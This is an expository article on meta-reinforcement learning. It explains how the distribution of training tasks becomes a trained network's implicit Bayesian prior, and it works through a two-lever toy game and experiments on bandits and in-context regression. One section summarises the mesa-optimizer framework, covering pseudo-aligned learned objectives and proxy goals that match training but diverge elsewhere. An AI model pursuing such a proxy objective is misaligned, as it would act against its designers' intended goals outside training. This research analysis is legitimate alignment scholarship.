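# The implicit prior and objective of a meta-learned learner

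## What is a meta-learned learner, and what does it mean to call it Bayes-optimal?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is machine learning that trains a system on many related tasks so that it learns each new one faster. One branch uses reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and changes so as to collect more. In memory-based meta-reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network with a memory, and the trained network is itself a learner. Even with all its weights frozen, its performance on a new task improves with experience.

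In theory, if such a network is trained as far as it can be, it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other way of behaving would earn more reward on average, given how often each task came up in training. Bayes-optimality describes what the network does, not what it is trying to do, if it is trying to do anything. The two are easy to confuse because "it maximises expected reward" sounds like the description of a goal.

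### Two levels of learning

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), from DeepMind, and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), from Berkeley and OpenAI, described nearly the same set-up in the same month. In both, learning happens at two speeds.

The slow level is outer training. A computer samples a task θ from the task distribution p(θ), and the network acts on that task for a set number of steps. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to favor behavior that earned more reward, and the computer wipes the network's memory before sampling a new task. This process pushes up the outer return, which is the total reward averaged over the task distribution. The tasks keep changing and the network isn't told which one it faces, so when different tasks call for different actions, a routine for finding out which task it is does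 better than a fixed routine, which does badly on some of them.

The fast level is what remains when the weights stop changing. The trained network with frozen weights is the inner learner. Its memory, a pattern of activity that it carries from one step to the next, still changes with every input, and it adapts through that alone. In the description that Duan and colleagues give, the weights encode a "fast" learning algorithm, the activations store that algorithm's running state, and a "slow" algorithm sets the weights. They use the word "trial" for the stretch of experience on one task during which the network keeps its memory. A trial may contain several episodes, such as several walks through the same maze. (Wang and colleagues call this whole stretch an "episode" and use "trial" for a single choice within it, which is a trap for anyone reading the two papers side by side.)

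At each step the network receives the current observation, its own last action and the last reward. Duan and colleagues add a flag that marks the end of an episode. An ordinary reinforcement-learning program doesn't need the reward as an input, because the training algorithm uses it to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed after training, so information about the result of an action can reach the network only through its inputs. Wang and colleagues checked this by removing only the reward from the inputs, and performance fell to chance on all their bandit tasks.

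The word "reward" can refer to three things here. The task reward is the reward function of the current task. The reward input is the number fed to the network to represent the last reward. The outer return is the average that outer training maximises. In ordinary training the three rise and fall together, because the reward input matches the task reward and the outer return adds up task rewards, but they are not guaranteed to do so afterwards.

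Both groups began with bandits, problems in which the player repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown payouts. Wang and colleagues gave each of two arms a random probability of paying out, trained a network on 20,000 such bandits of 100 pulls each, then froze it and tested it on new ones. It lost less reward than two standard hand-written methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, a rule proven optimal for bandits of this kind. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they reflect the method's best performance rather than its typical performance.

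A second experiment from the same paper shows more clearly what the inner learner had learned. The network had only five pulls on eleven arms. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1, and the good arm changed at random between tasks. The eleventh arm never paid more than 1, but its payment encoded which arm was good. For example, a payment of 0.2 meant the second arm. On the first pull, the eleventh arm has the lowest average payment, 0.55 against 1.4 for any other arm. The trained network pulled it once anyway, then pulled the good arm four times. Thompson sampling searched through the candidate arms instead, even when the experimenters gave it the true probabilities.

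That skill is specific to the tasks used in training. Networks trained on two-armed bandits with linked payouts did well on other linked pairs, but this training made them worse at bandits with independent arms.

### Acting when the task is unknown

To say what the best possible inner learner would do, one needs a way to describe uncertainty about the task, and the usual one is Bayesian. A prior is a set of probabilities over the possibilities before any data. A posterior is the same set after the data have come in. If h is the history so far, Bayes' rule gives the posterior over tasks as

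p(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) × P(h | θ),

where P(h | θ) is the probability that task θ would have produced the observations and rewards in h, given the actions in it. A task gains credence to the extent that it made the history likely.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a coin with an unknown bias as an example. If every bias is equally probable beforehand, the probability of heads on the next toss is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). That is one half before the first toss, and four fifths if the first three tosses are all heads. The order of the tosses makes no difference, so a learner needs to remember only the number of heads and the number of tosses. Similarly, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) notes that an optimal player of a bandit with independent win-or-lose arms needs to remember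 only the number of successes and failures on each arm.

Most reinforcement learning assumes that the current state of the world contains everything relevant to the next action. In chess, for example, how the pieces reached their positions hardly matters. The assumption fails when the task is unknown, because the agent cannot observe one part of the state, the identity of the task. This situation is called a partially observable decision process. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), one referee described sampling a task as a random first step, with an outcome hidden from the agent, in one large decision problem. The same referee doubted that "learning how to learn" was the right name for this, and thought it far more likely that the networks were just learning a better prior.

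When part of the state is hidden, two moments can look identical but call for different actions because of what happened earlier. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that uses only the visible state has to treat them alike. The best policy therefore generally depends on history, as *MAMBA* (2024) states. Instead of the full history, it is enough to keep the posterior over tasks, which this literature calls the belief, and choose each action using the visible state and the belief together. Treating the two as a single, larger state turns the problem back into an ordinary one. Duan and colleagues trace this idea to the control theory of 1960, and it is still the standard framing in recent work such as *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025).

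Bayes-optimality can now have an exact definition. For a policy π and a trial of T steps, let

J(π) = Σ_θ p(θ) × E[r₁ + … + r_T | π, θ].

The expectation is π's average total reward when the task is θ, and the sum weights each task by its prior probability. A policy is Bayes-optimal for the prior p if no policy scores higher on J. If p is the task distribution, J is also the outer return. This is the core of the argument that full optimisation makes the inner learner Bayes-optimal, with the task distribution as its implicit prior. An implicit prior is the set of beliefs about tasks that the learner acts as if it held before seeing any data.

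A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average return over tasks drawn from a prior, so it can do badly on a rare task if that improves its return on common tasks enough to compensate. A policy that is optimal for one prior may be poor for another. Researchers measure the shortfall on a single task by the per-task regret, which is the return lost compared with a policy that knew the task from the start. A Bayes-optimal policy usually has some regret because it has to find out which task it faces.

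According to *VariBAD* (2019), a Bayes-optimal policy explores only insofar as exploring raises the expected return before time runs out. In the eleven-armed bandit, giving up a little expected reward on the first pull was worth it because four pulls remained in which to use the information, but it would have been a waste on the last pull. The policy therefore has to account for what it will know later and how it will act on that knowledge, which *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls having to "plan through its own learning". Computing such a plan exactly is infeasible for most interesting problems, which is a large part of the appeal of training a network to approximate it.

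*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives two conditions for a network to approximate the Bayes-optimal learner: the network must be expressive enough, and training must find the global optimum. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training reaches the optimum "very strong", and early experiments support that judgment. On a bandit task with five arms and ten pulls, Duan's network earned an average reward of 6.7, and the Gittins index earned 6.6. (The index is exactly optimal only for a game without a fixed end, and Duan's team had to approximate it, so a network can slightly outscore it in a short game.) With fifty arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the index 463.7. The same network closed that gap when the researchers trained it to imitate the index directly, so it had the capacity, and outer training had failed to find the solution. Wang and colleagues found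 a similar problem in a visual task where the network had to learn which of two unfamiliar images carried a reward. With the best settings and the better of two architectures, 43% of training runs reached the performance ceiling.

A gap of this kind seems most likely when exploration looks very different from exploitation. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the history contains everything needed to compute the belief, so networks like Duan's can in principle learn Bayes-optimal behaviour. In practice, they may struggle when exploration takes many steps and looks nothing like the exploitation that follows. Each is hard to learn without the other, since information doesn't increase a network's reward until the network can use it.

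### Two levers and ten pulls

A toy problem small enough to work out by hand will help separate these ideas. A player has ten pulls and two levers to choose from. The steady lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The uncertain lever gives a reward of 1 on every pull if the task is "good" and 0 on every pull if it is "bad". Outer training samples good tasks with probability p and bad tasks with probability 1 − p, and the task stays the same for all ten pulls of a trial. The player can also see a lamp, which in training lights whenever a pull gives a reward of 1.

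A single number p, the prior probability of a good task, specifies the task distribution. The levers look the same in both kinds of task, so the problem is partially observable. Pulling the steady lever leaves the probability of a good task unchanged, because that lever pays 0.6 in both kinds. One pull on the uncertain lever moves the posterior to 1 or 0. Whether that pull is worth the risk depends on p and on how many pulls are left. The lamp accompanies some payments but doesn't affect them, and the rules of the game don't guarantee that it will keep accompanying them after training.

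### What training optimised, and what the learner optimises

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the vocabulary that most people now use to discuss a learned system's goals. It distinguishes what a system was optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. Its example is a bottle cap, which a designer shaped to keep water in the bottle, though nothing inside the cap searches for ways to do that.

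Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for a learned model that internally searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. (They chose "mesa", for below, as the opposite of "meta", for above.) That objective is its mesa-objective. Whether a system is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal structure, so good results alone do not make it one. A system's behavioural objective is the one its behaviour appears to maximise, whatever happens inside it. They define it formally as whatever a perfect method for inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective. A bottle cap's might be "score 1 for doing what a bottle cap does, and 0 for anything else", which is accurate but uninformative.

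If a network is a mesa-optimizer, its mesa-objective need not match the training objective, because the programmers specified only the training objective, and training selected whatever inner workings scored well on it. A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the training objective across distributions, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree on training data but differ elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in training mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors, head for the red objects, or fail at both. Reaching something red is a proxy, a goal that produces nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training but different behaviour in some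 other situations.

Hubinger and colleagues also wrote in 2019 that meta-learning research like the two 2016 papers from Wang's and Duan's groups seemed closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other existing work in machine learning. They based this tentative remark on the groups' claims that their networks ran a learning procedure of their own, not on evidence of a search inside one, and a procedure can learn without searching. They also warned that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, partly because "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

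Suppose that outer training has gone perfectly in the two-lever game, so the inner learner is optimal on average over its training tasks. Someone watching a trial sees it pull the uncertain lever, sees the lamp light, and sees it pull the same lever nine more times. The learner's objective may be the payments in the task it has inferred it is in, the average payment over all tasks, good and bad, which is what training maximised, or the lit lamp itself. Or it may have no definite objective, and the ten pulls may be only a set of reactions that training left behind. All four accounts fit what the watcher saw, so the trial doesn't settle what the learner's objective is, or whether it has one.

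## How does the distribution of training tasks become the learner's prior?

In the two-lever game, whether pulling the uncertain lever is worthwhile depends on p, the share of good tasks in training. The network is never given p, and the training algorithm has no step that applies Bayes' rule. Ortega and colleagues showed how training still builds the task distribution into the network. Their derivation starts with prediction, where the mathematics is simplest, and then extends to reward.

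### A network that only predicts

Suppose that the network takes no actions. Outer training samples a task θ with probability p(θ), the task produces a sequence of observations x, and before each observation the network gives a probability to everything that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to what did come next yields π(x), its probability for the whole sequence. The penalty is the log-loss, −log π(x), which is small if the network gave the sequence a high probability and large if it gave a low one. The expected loss is

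L(π) = Σ_θ p(θ) × Σ_x P(x | θ) × [−log π(x)].

Computing this sum directly is usually infeasible, so outer training estimates it by sampling many tasks, taking one sequence from each and averaging the losses. The task distribution affects the estimate only through how often each task is sampled.

The penalty for a sequence depends on the sequence and on π(x), but not on which task produced the sequence. One can therefore add up the tasks first. Write

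P(x) = Σ_θ p(θ) × P(x | θ),

and the expected loss becomes −Σ_x P(x) log π(x). P is called the mixture. It combines the probabilities from all the task models, each weighted by how often training samples that task.

The mixture is also the best possible predictor. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, give a short proof. Subtract the mixture's own expected loss from that of any other predictor, and what remains is

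Σ_x P(x) × log [P(x) / π(x)],

which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only if π and P agree on every sequence. A network that reaches the minimum loss must therefore give each sequence exactly the probability that the mixture gives it.

That may sound as though the network learns a bland average of its tasks. It doesn't, because a predictor that matches the mixture on whole sequences must also match it on each next step. After a history h, the mixture's probability for the next observation x′ is

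P(x′ | h) = P(h, x′) / P(h) = Σ_θ p(θ | h) × P(x′ | θ, h).

The first equality is the definition of conditional probability. The second comes from writing out the mixture, and the resulting weights are the posterior probabilities given by Bayes' rule. The network's prediction shifts towards whichever tasks fit the history.

Suppose training uses two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and samples the first coin in 20% of trials. Out of 1,000 trials, about 260 open with heads: 180 with the first coin and 80 with the second. In about 170 of those 260, the next toss is also heads. To minimise its loss, the network must therefore put the chance of a second head at 170/260, or about 65%, which is also the figure Bayes' rule gives. The network can learn this frequency without having to apply Bayes' rule, because the two coins already occur in their posterior proportions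 among the trials that open with heads. This is why Ortega and colleagues describe training samples as "implicitly filtered" by Bayes' rule.

The result is usually called amortised inference, because training works out the inference rule once and the frozen network then reuses it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, gives the same account of language models that learn a task from a few examples in their input.

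The argument holds only if each trial starts from the same memory state, so that nothing left over from the last task counts as evidence about the new one. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) makes this reset the first step of its training loop. The network also needs a memory. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor without memory, however large, cannot in general approach the mixture, because the posterior weights depend on the history. Their argument extends to predictors that can look back only a fixed number of steps.

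An unfavourable prior does limited harm to a learner that only predicts. The mixture's total log-loss on a sequence from task θ exceeds the loss of a predictor that knew the task by at most −log p(θ). So a task that makes up one in a thousand training samples adds at most about ten bits of loss, however long the sequence is. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the posterior concentrates around the true task at a rate that depends on the training distribution, provided that the task has positive prior probability and some technical conditions hold. Both results assume that the data keep arriving whatever the predictor does, which is not guaranteed for a learner that acts.

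### Adding reward

Once the network acts, its choices affect the data it learns from, and nobody knows the best choices in advance. Outer training therefore has to average over tasks and improve the policy at the same time. In the version Ortega and colleagues describe, the network starts with random actions and gradually moves towards those with the highest estimated value.

The task distribution supplies the weights p(θ) in the outer return J(π), which averages the policy's return over tasks. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that such an average equals the policy's value in a single mixture environment, and interprets the weights as prior degrees of belief.

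Now take a history h, t steps long, that the policy reaches with positive probability. The reward it can still expect is

V(π | h) = Σ_θ p(θ | h) × E[r_{t+1} + … + r_T | π, θ, h].

The posterior appears because, among all the trials that pass through h, each task occurs in proportion to its posterior probability. (Only what followed the actions in h is evidence about the task, since the network could not observe the task when it chose them.) The part of J that depends on how the policy behaves after h is Pr(h) × V(π | h), where Pr(h) is the probability of reaching h. If Pr(h) is positive and some other way of continuing from h had a higher V, a policy that can use its whole history could raise J by switching to that continuation after h and changing nothing else. So a policy that maximises J must maximise posterior expected return after every history that it reaches with positive probability.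 If Pr(h) is zero, the continuation does not affect J and can be anything.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) use this argument in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*: the policy can condition on the history, so one can optimise the action after each history separately. *ContraBAR* (2023) notes that in principle one could also compute the optimal policy directly by working backwards from the last step, but that means doing it for every possible history.

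### When the uncertain lever is worth a try

In the two-lever game, working backwards takes a few lines. If the player tries the uncertain lever first and the task is good, it earns 1 on that pull and 1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 10. If the task is bad, it earns nothing on the first pull, switches, and collects 0.6 nine times, for a total of 5.4. The expected return from trying is therefore

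10p + 5.4(1 − p) = 5.4 + 4.6p,

against 6 for ten pulls on the steady lever. Trying pays if p is at least 0.6/4.6, or about 0.13. Trying later is never better than trying at once, because a pull on the steady lever reveals nothing and leaves fewer pulls in which to use the information.

With p = 0.2, trying the other lever is worth 6.32, so the optimal learner explores. With p = 0.1 it is worth 5.86, so the optimal learner pulls the steady lever ten times in every trial. In a good task it then earns 6 when it could have earned 10, and because its posterior after the last pull is still 0.1, it never learns that the task was good. Acting differs from predicting in that the prior determines whether the learner collects the evidence that would overturn it, so more experience of this kind would never correct the learner.

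This is not a failure of the learner, because its average regret is lower than that of a learner that always tries the uncertain lever. The meta-learned learner's regret is 4 in a good task and zero in a bad one, which averages 0.4 when one task in ten is good. Always trying the uncertain lever gives no regret in good tasks and 0.6 in bad ones, an average of 0.54.

The threshold also falls as the trial gets longer. With T pulls, it is 0.6/(0.4T + 0.6), which is 0.6 for a single pull and about 0.015 for a hundred. A learner with a prior of 0.1 would therefore explore if it had a hundred pulls.

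The quantity that training optimises also affects the learner's behaviour. Ortega and colleagues also describe training a network to predict, under log-loss, what an expert who knew the task would do. By the same argument as for prediction, the optimal network chooses each expert's action with a probability equal to the posterior probability of that expert's task. This is Thompson sampling, the hand-written method that Wang and colleagues used as a comparison. In the lever game with p = 0.1, such a network would pull the uncertain lever one time in ten until it learned which task it was in, and would earn about 5.81 on average. It would behave differently from the learner that never explores, although both have the same tasks and prior.

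### What the derivation assumes

All of this describes the best possible network. An actual network matches it only if it has enough expressive power and its training reaches the optimum. Genewein and colleagues call these conditions realizability and convergence.

Convergence can fail in a game much like this one. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, built a bandit whose first arm always gave more reward than the average arm but less than the best one. The network of Duan and colleagues collected a total reward of 56.1 on it, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling and 127.7 for Norman and Clune's method, which trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. They report that longer training didn't help.

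Norman and Clune's explanation also applies to the levers. An untrained network that pulls the uncertain lever in a good task doesn't reliably go back to it. Until it learns to, that lever gives an average reward of only p per pull, which for p = 0.2 is a third of what the steady lever gives. Training therefore makes the network pull the uncertain lever less often, which leaves it fewer chances to learn to go back. The network ends up earning 6 in a game where 6.32 was possible. Some evidence supports their diagnosis, since the older methods did much better when two other test environments were modified so that exploring no longer meant giving up reward. A network stuck this way behaves just like a perfectly trained one with a prior below 0.13, so its behaviour would be a misleading guide to its training tasks.

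The remaining assumption is that tasks arrive in deployment with the same frequencies as in training, since those are the frequencies for which the inner learner is optimal. Suppose that training used p = 0.1 but half the tasks in deployment are good. The learner still earns 6 per trial, although trying the uncertain lever would now earn 7.7. Jiang and colleagues show that changing the frequencies doesn't affect the best action if the history already identifies the task and training gave that task positive probability. The change matters only where some uncertainty remains. In this game, one pull of the uncertain lever identifies the task, so p can affect only the decision whether to make that pull.

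### What sets the prior in practice

The p(θ) in these formulas is the weight that each task carried in the updates to the network. It may differ from the designer's beliefs about the world, and even from the distribution the designer wrote down.

A task's weight in the prior depends on both how often training samples it and how heavily its loss is weighted. Because p(θ) only multiplies a task's loss or return, multiplying that loss or return by a further weight w(θ) gives an effective prior proportional to p(θ) × w(θ). If one task in ten is good and the designer counts every good trial three times, the effective probability of a good task is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25, and the optimal learner explores. Scaling a task's reward within the outer return has the same effect, which makes it harder to infer the prior from behaviour.

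A curriculum, which is a training schedule that favours the tasks from which the network currently has most to learn, can unintentionally shift the prior. Jiang and colleagues trained agents to cross up to eight rooms and then eat either an apple or a banana, but the agents could not see which fruit was correct. The apple was correct 70% of the time and earned a reward of 3, while a correct banana earned 10. At that frequency, always choosing the banana is best, with an expected reward of 3.0 against 2.1 for the apple. The apple becomes the better choice only if it is correct more than 77% of the time. Of the three training methods compared, agents did worst when the curriculum also controlled which fruit was correct, because it kept changing how often the apple was correct and therefore which choice was best. They did best when the frequency was fixed at 70% and the curriculum varied only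 the rooms.

Jiang and colleagues also found a way to give agents more practice on rare cases without distorting their prior. In a car-racing game with invisible ice, their method sent agents to icy tracks more often than such tracks would naturally occur. For each update, it used a second simulator to draw the next state and the reward from the posterior under the true frequency of ice. These agents averaged 616 points at realistic ice levels, compared with 543 for agents trained with the ordinary curriculum, and they also coped better with heavy ice. The method requires the true frequencies and a simulator that can start from any state.

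Training also samples only a limited number of tasks. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the prior in meta-reinforcement learning as "represented by a finite set" of sampled tasks. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (2022) treats this as the central difficulty, because the designer doesn't know the true prior and has only a sample from it. In the lever game, suppose that good tasks make up 20% of the source, and that a designer draws 20 tasks once and trains on them repeatedly. About one time in five, two or fewer of the 20 will be good. The effective p is then at most 0.1, and a perfectly trained network will never pull the uncertain lever. Real networks don't always match the prior given by the finite set. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), they matched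 it when there were few training tasks but departed from it when there were many.

Nobody has to choose the tasks. Ortega and colleagues point out that meta-learning can arise when a network trains on one long stream of data from a single source. If the network has finitely many possible memory states, at least one of them must recur infinitely often in an endless stream. If we cut the stream each time that state recurs, the pieces look like separate trials that all begin from the same memory. The hidden condition of the source at each cut serves as the task, and how often each condition occurs at the cuts serves as p(θ). Meta-learning from a single stream is therefore possible, but not necessarily common, and Ortega and colleagues add that it would be hard to control what the network learns this way.

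### Where the network keeps its prior

In a trained recurrent network, the prior shows up in the state from which every trial begins and in how far each observation moves the network from that state. The network doesn't store a list of tasks and their probabilities. Some methods give the network an explicit posterior to maintain, and *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contrasts them with recurrent networks like Duan's, in which any belief is implicit in the network's workings.

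For the coin in the first section, the rule for predicting heads, (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), is optimal if training samples every bias equally often. If training instead samples biases from a Beta(½, ½) prior, which favours lopsided coins, the optimal prediction is (heads so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1). Genewein and colleagues use this second rule as one of their baselines. Changing the prior here changes only the constants added to the counts. Both rules give heads a 50% chance on the first toss, but after three heads in a row, the first gives 80% and the second 87.5%.

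A network trained on reward may retain even less. A predictor trained on the uncertain lever's payments has to output p as its first prediction, while a player's choice only has to reflect whether p is above or below 0.13. The optimal players for p = 0.2 and p = 0.9 follow the same rule of pulling the uncertain lever and staying with it if it pays, so the objective doesn't require their networks to differ.

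This makes the prior hard to inspect and set. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that designers neither know nor control what prior such a learner has, or even which hidden variable the prior is about. It proposes training across many priors instead of one. Before each new task, the network receives data from several other tasks drawn from the same prior, so a user can change the prior by changing those data. In the lever game, the network would first receive a few earlier trials from the same source. It would still need to estimate which priors are common, based on how often each one came up in training.

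## Do trained networks act on that prior?

Trained networks come very close to acting on the prior that the theory predicts when tasks are simple enough for the optimal solution to be known and every trial brings a new task. The best evidence is from Mikulik and colleagues, who compared networks with Bayes-optimal learners on fourteen families of tasks. Networks trained on a limited list of tasks are less predictable. Large language models can't be compared with an optimal learner in this way because nobody can write down their task distribution.

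### Fourteen families of small tasks

Ten of the families were prediction tasks. The network observed coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from an exponential or Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and before each observation it gave probabilities for what would come next. The other four families were two-armed bandits with either win-or-lose or Gaussian rewards. Each trial lasted 20 steps, and during outer training each trial used new task parameters drawn from a fixed prior. The networks were LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, and the results cover ten training runs per family.

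Some families differed only in their prior, so a network could not do well on all of them with one general-purpose rule. Three of these families used coins. The first drew the coin's bias uniformly from 0 to 1, the second from Beta(½, ½), which favours lopsided coins, and the third from Beta(1, 5), which favours coins that mostly land tails. The optimal probabilities of heads on the first toss are 50%, 50% and 17%, respectively. After one head, they rise to 67%, 75% and 29%.

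For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues summed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal prediction and the network's over each trial, then averaged the totals over 500 trials. For the bandits, they compared the rewards earned instead of the choices made, because several policies can be equally good. If two arms look identical, for example, either is an optimal first pull. On both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal learner. The training runs differed early on but converged on the same behaviour.

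The reward measure provides less evidence about the prior than the prediction measure does. A bandit player that matches the optimal reward acts well for its training distribution, but many other priors could have led to the same actions, as in the two-lever game.

### Looking for the counts in the network's memory

If a network predicts coin tosses the same way as the optimal learner, its memory should be translatable into the optimal learner's two counts, of heads and of tosses, and back. Mikulik and colleagues tested both directions. They gave the network and the optimal learner the same history and compressed the network's memory, which held 64 numbers for prediction tasks and 512 for bandits, to the two to four dimensions the optimal learner needs. They then trained a small separate network to translate one learner's state into the other's. A good translation had to be close to the right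 state and produce the right output from that state.

The compression kept between 88% and 97% of the variation in the trained networks' memories and between 93% and 98% in the untrained networks'. The untrained figure was higher in ten of the fourteen families, so the high trained figures don't show that training organised the memory around the counts. Untrained bandit networks also did well on translating states. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own memory state, so a translator can recover the counts even though the network doesn't use them. The comparison of outputs is therefore the more informative part of the test.

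After training, that comparison succeeded in one direction. Translating the network's memory into the optimal learner's state, and reading off what the optimal learner would do there, gave nearly the same output as the network. Translating the other way sometimes gave a different output. The likely reason is that the networks remember more than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but a network may store them differently, and the counts alone cannot tell a translator which one occurred. Training does not penalise this extra detail. (The method may add some error of its own, because it sets the unused dimensions of the network's memory to their averages.)

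All these comparisons used inputs from the training distribution. The bandit inputs were narrower still, because the trained network generated the histories that both learners were given. The tests went beyond training only in length. Some ran for 30 steps, and the networks still behaved nearly optimally. The experiments therefore support the claim about the prior for histories like those in training, but they don't test what a network does after a history that was rare or impossible in training. They also examine the networks' beliefs and actions, not whether the networks have an objective.

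### Which prior comes from a limited list of tasks?

Every trial in those experiments drew a new coin or bandit, so the network in effect trained on the whole distribution. A network trained on a finite list of tasks drawn from a wider distribution could learn either the list or that distribution as its prior.

The difference shows on a new task. Suppose training used only the two coins from the previous section, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time, and a new coin then gives 12 heads and 8 tails. A learner whose prior contains only those two coins assigns about a 90% chance to heads on the next toss, because it considers no other coins and the 10% coin fits the data far worse. A learner whose prior covers every bias evenly assigns 13/22, or about 59%.

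Minimising the training loss requires the first kind of learner. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested whether training produces it. They used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which can use everything earlier in the input sequence to make each prediction. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers that determined how inputs related to outputs. The network saw up to 16 noisy examples from one task and predicted each output from its input and the earlier examples. Researchers call it in-context learning when an inner learner adapts to examples in its input.

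The researchers drew a fixed number of tasks from a Gaussian distribution, trained a network on those tasks alone, and compared it with two exact solutions. One was optimal for the training tasks. The other was optimal for the whole Gaussian and is equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method that pulls its estimates towards zero.

With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the solution for the list and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, the network approached ridge regression much faster than the solution for the list did. More training on the same tasks pulled the network back towards the solution for the list, but only up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 and 33,000). Above that threshold, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the solution for the list would have had a lower training loss.

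Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network behaved this way because it could not remember so many tasks precisely. They replaced each listed task with a small cloud of similar ones and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than the solution based on these clouds.

The threshold also depended on the network. For a smaller transformer it was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and adding layers to that transformer raised it. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered it. Two networks trained on the same tasks can therefore have different implicit priors.

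### Why the answer changes during training

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, repeated the comparison on regression, classification, and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. They call the solution for the list the memorizing predictor and the solution for the source the generalizing predictor. In all three settings, most of their transformers behaved like one or the other. With an intermediate number of tasks, the same network often behaved like the generalizing predictor early in training and like the memorizing predictor later, losing some of its ability to handle new tasks.

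To explain this, they treat outer training as a gradual choice between the two predictors. After N training steps, the log of the odds in favour of memorizing is

γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK,

where ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity, and γ and α are fitted constants. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the list. The generalizing predictor for the urn only counts the balls of each colour and adds one to each count, however many urns there are. Early in training the complexity penalty decides the matter, and later the difference in loss outweighs it. A longer list raises the penalty, so the switch comes later.

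With three constants fitted to the networks' outputs, the formula predicted those outputs closely. It explained 97% of the variation in regression, agreed with the networks 92% of the time in classification, and gave a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. The measure of complexity is less well supported, because in three classification conditions Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the generalizing predictor's estimated complexity by five to get a good fit. They also fitted and checked the formula on sequences from the training tasks, so they have not shown that it predicts behaviour on new tasks.

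Wurgaft and colleagues claim to refute Raventós's finding that, above the threshold, longer training only moves a network towards ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, but faster towards the memorizing one. Raventós's group measured the distance to ridge regression, which fell in both studies, so the results are compatible. The two groups disagree about what would happen after much longer training. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the networks to turn back towards the memorizing predictor eventually, but they did not observe this with 256 or 512 tasks.

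Later theory gives some support to each side. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Above a certain number of tasks, the general solution appears first, lasts longer the more tasks there are, and then gives way to the specialised one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds two thresholds. One arises because memorizing slows down as tasks are added, while the general solution forms at about the same rate. The other probably comes from limited capacity, so a network without room to memorize every task may never switch to memorizing, however long it trains. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the networks did switch, but they settled on a mixture of stored knowledge and information from the input rather than pure memorizing.

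Midway through such a switch, an implicit prior describes the network less exactly. Wurgaft's formula describes the network's output as an average of the two predictors, with a weight that depends on training but not on the current data. A Bayesian learner with uncertainty about whether its task came from the list would update that weight as evidence came in. After 12 heads and 8 tails, for example, it would strongly favour the view that the coin was new.

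### Priors wider than the training tasks

In those regression experiments, the training tasks were spread over the whole space of possible tasks, so no new task came from an entirely unfamiliar region. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) removed this advantage by treating each regression task as a point on a sphere, training transformers on tasks from a cap around one pole, and testing them on tasks near the opposite pole. Networks trained on narrow caps failed the test, but they succeeded once the cap extended about 120 degrees from the pole. This threshold stayed about the same when the tasks had more dimensions.

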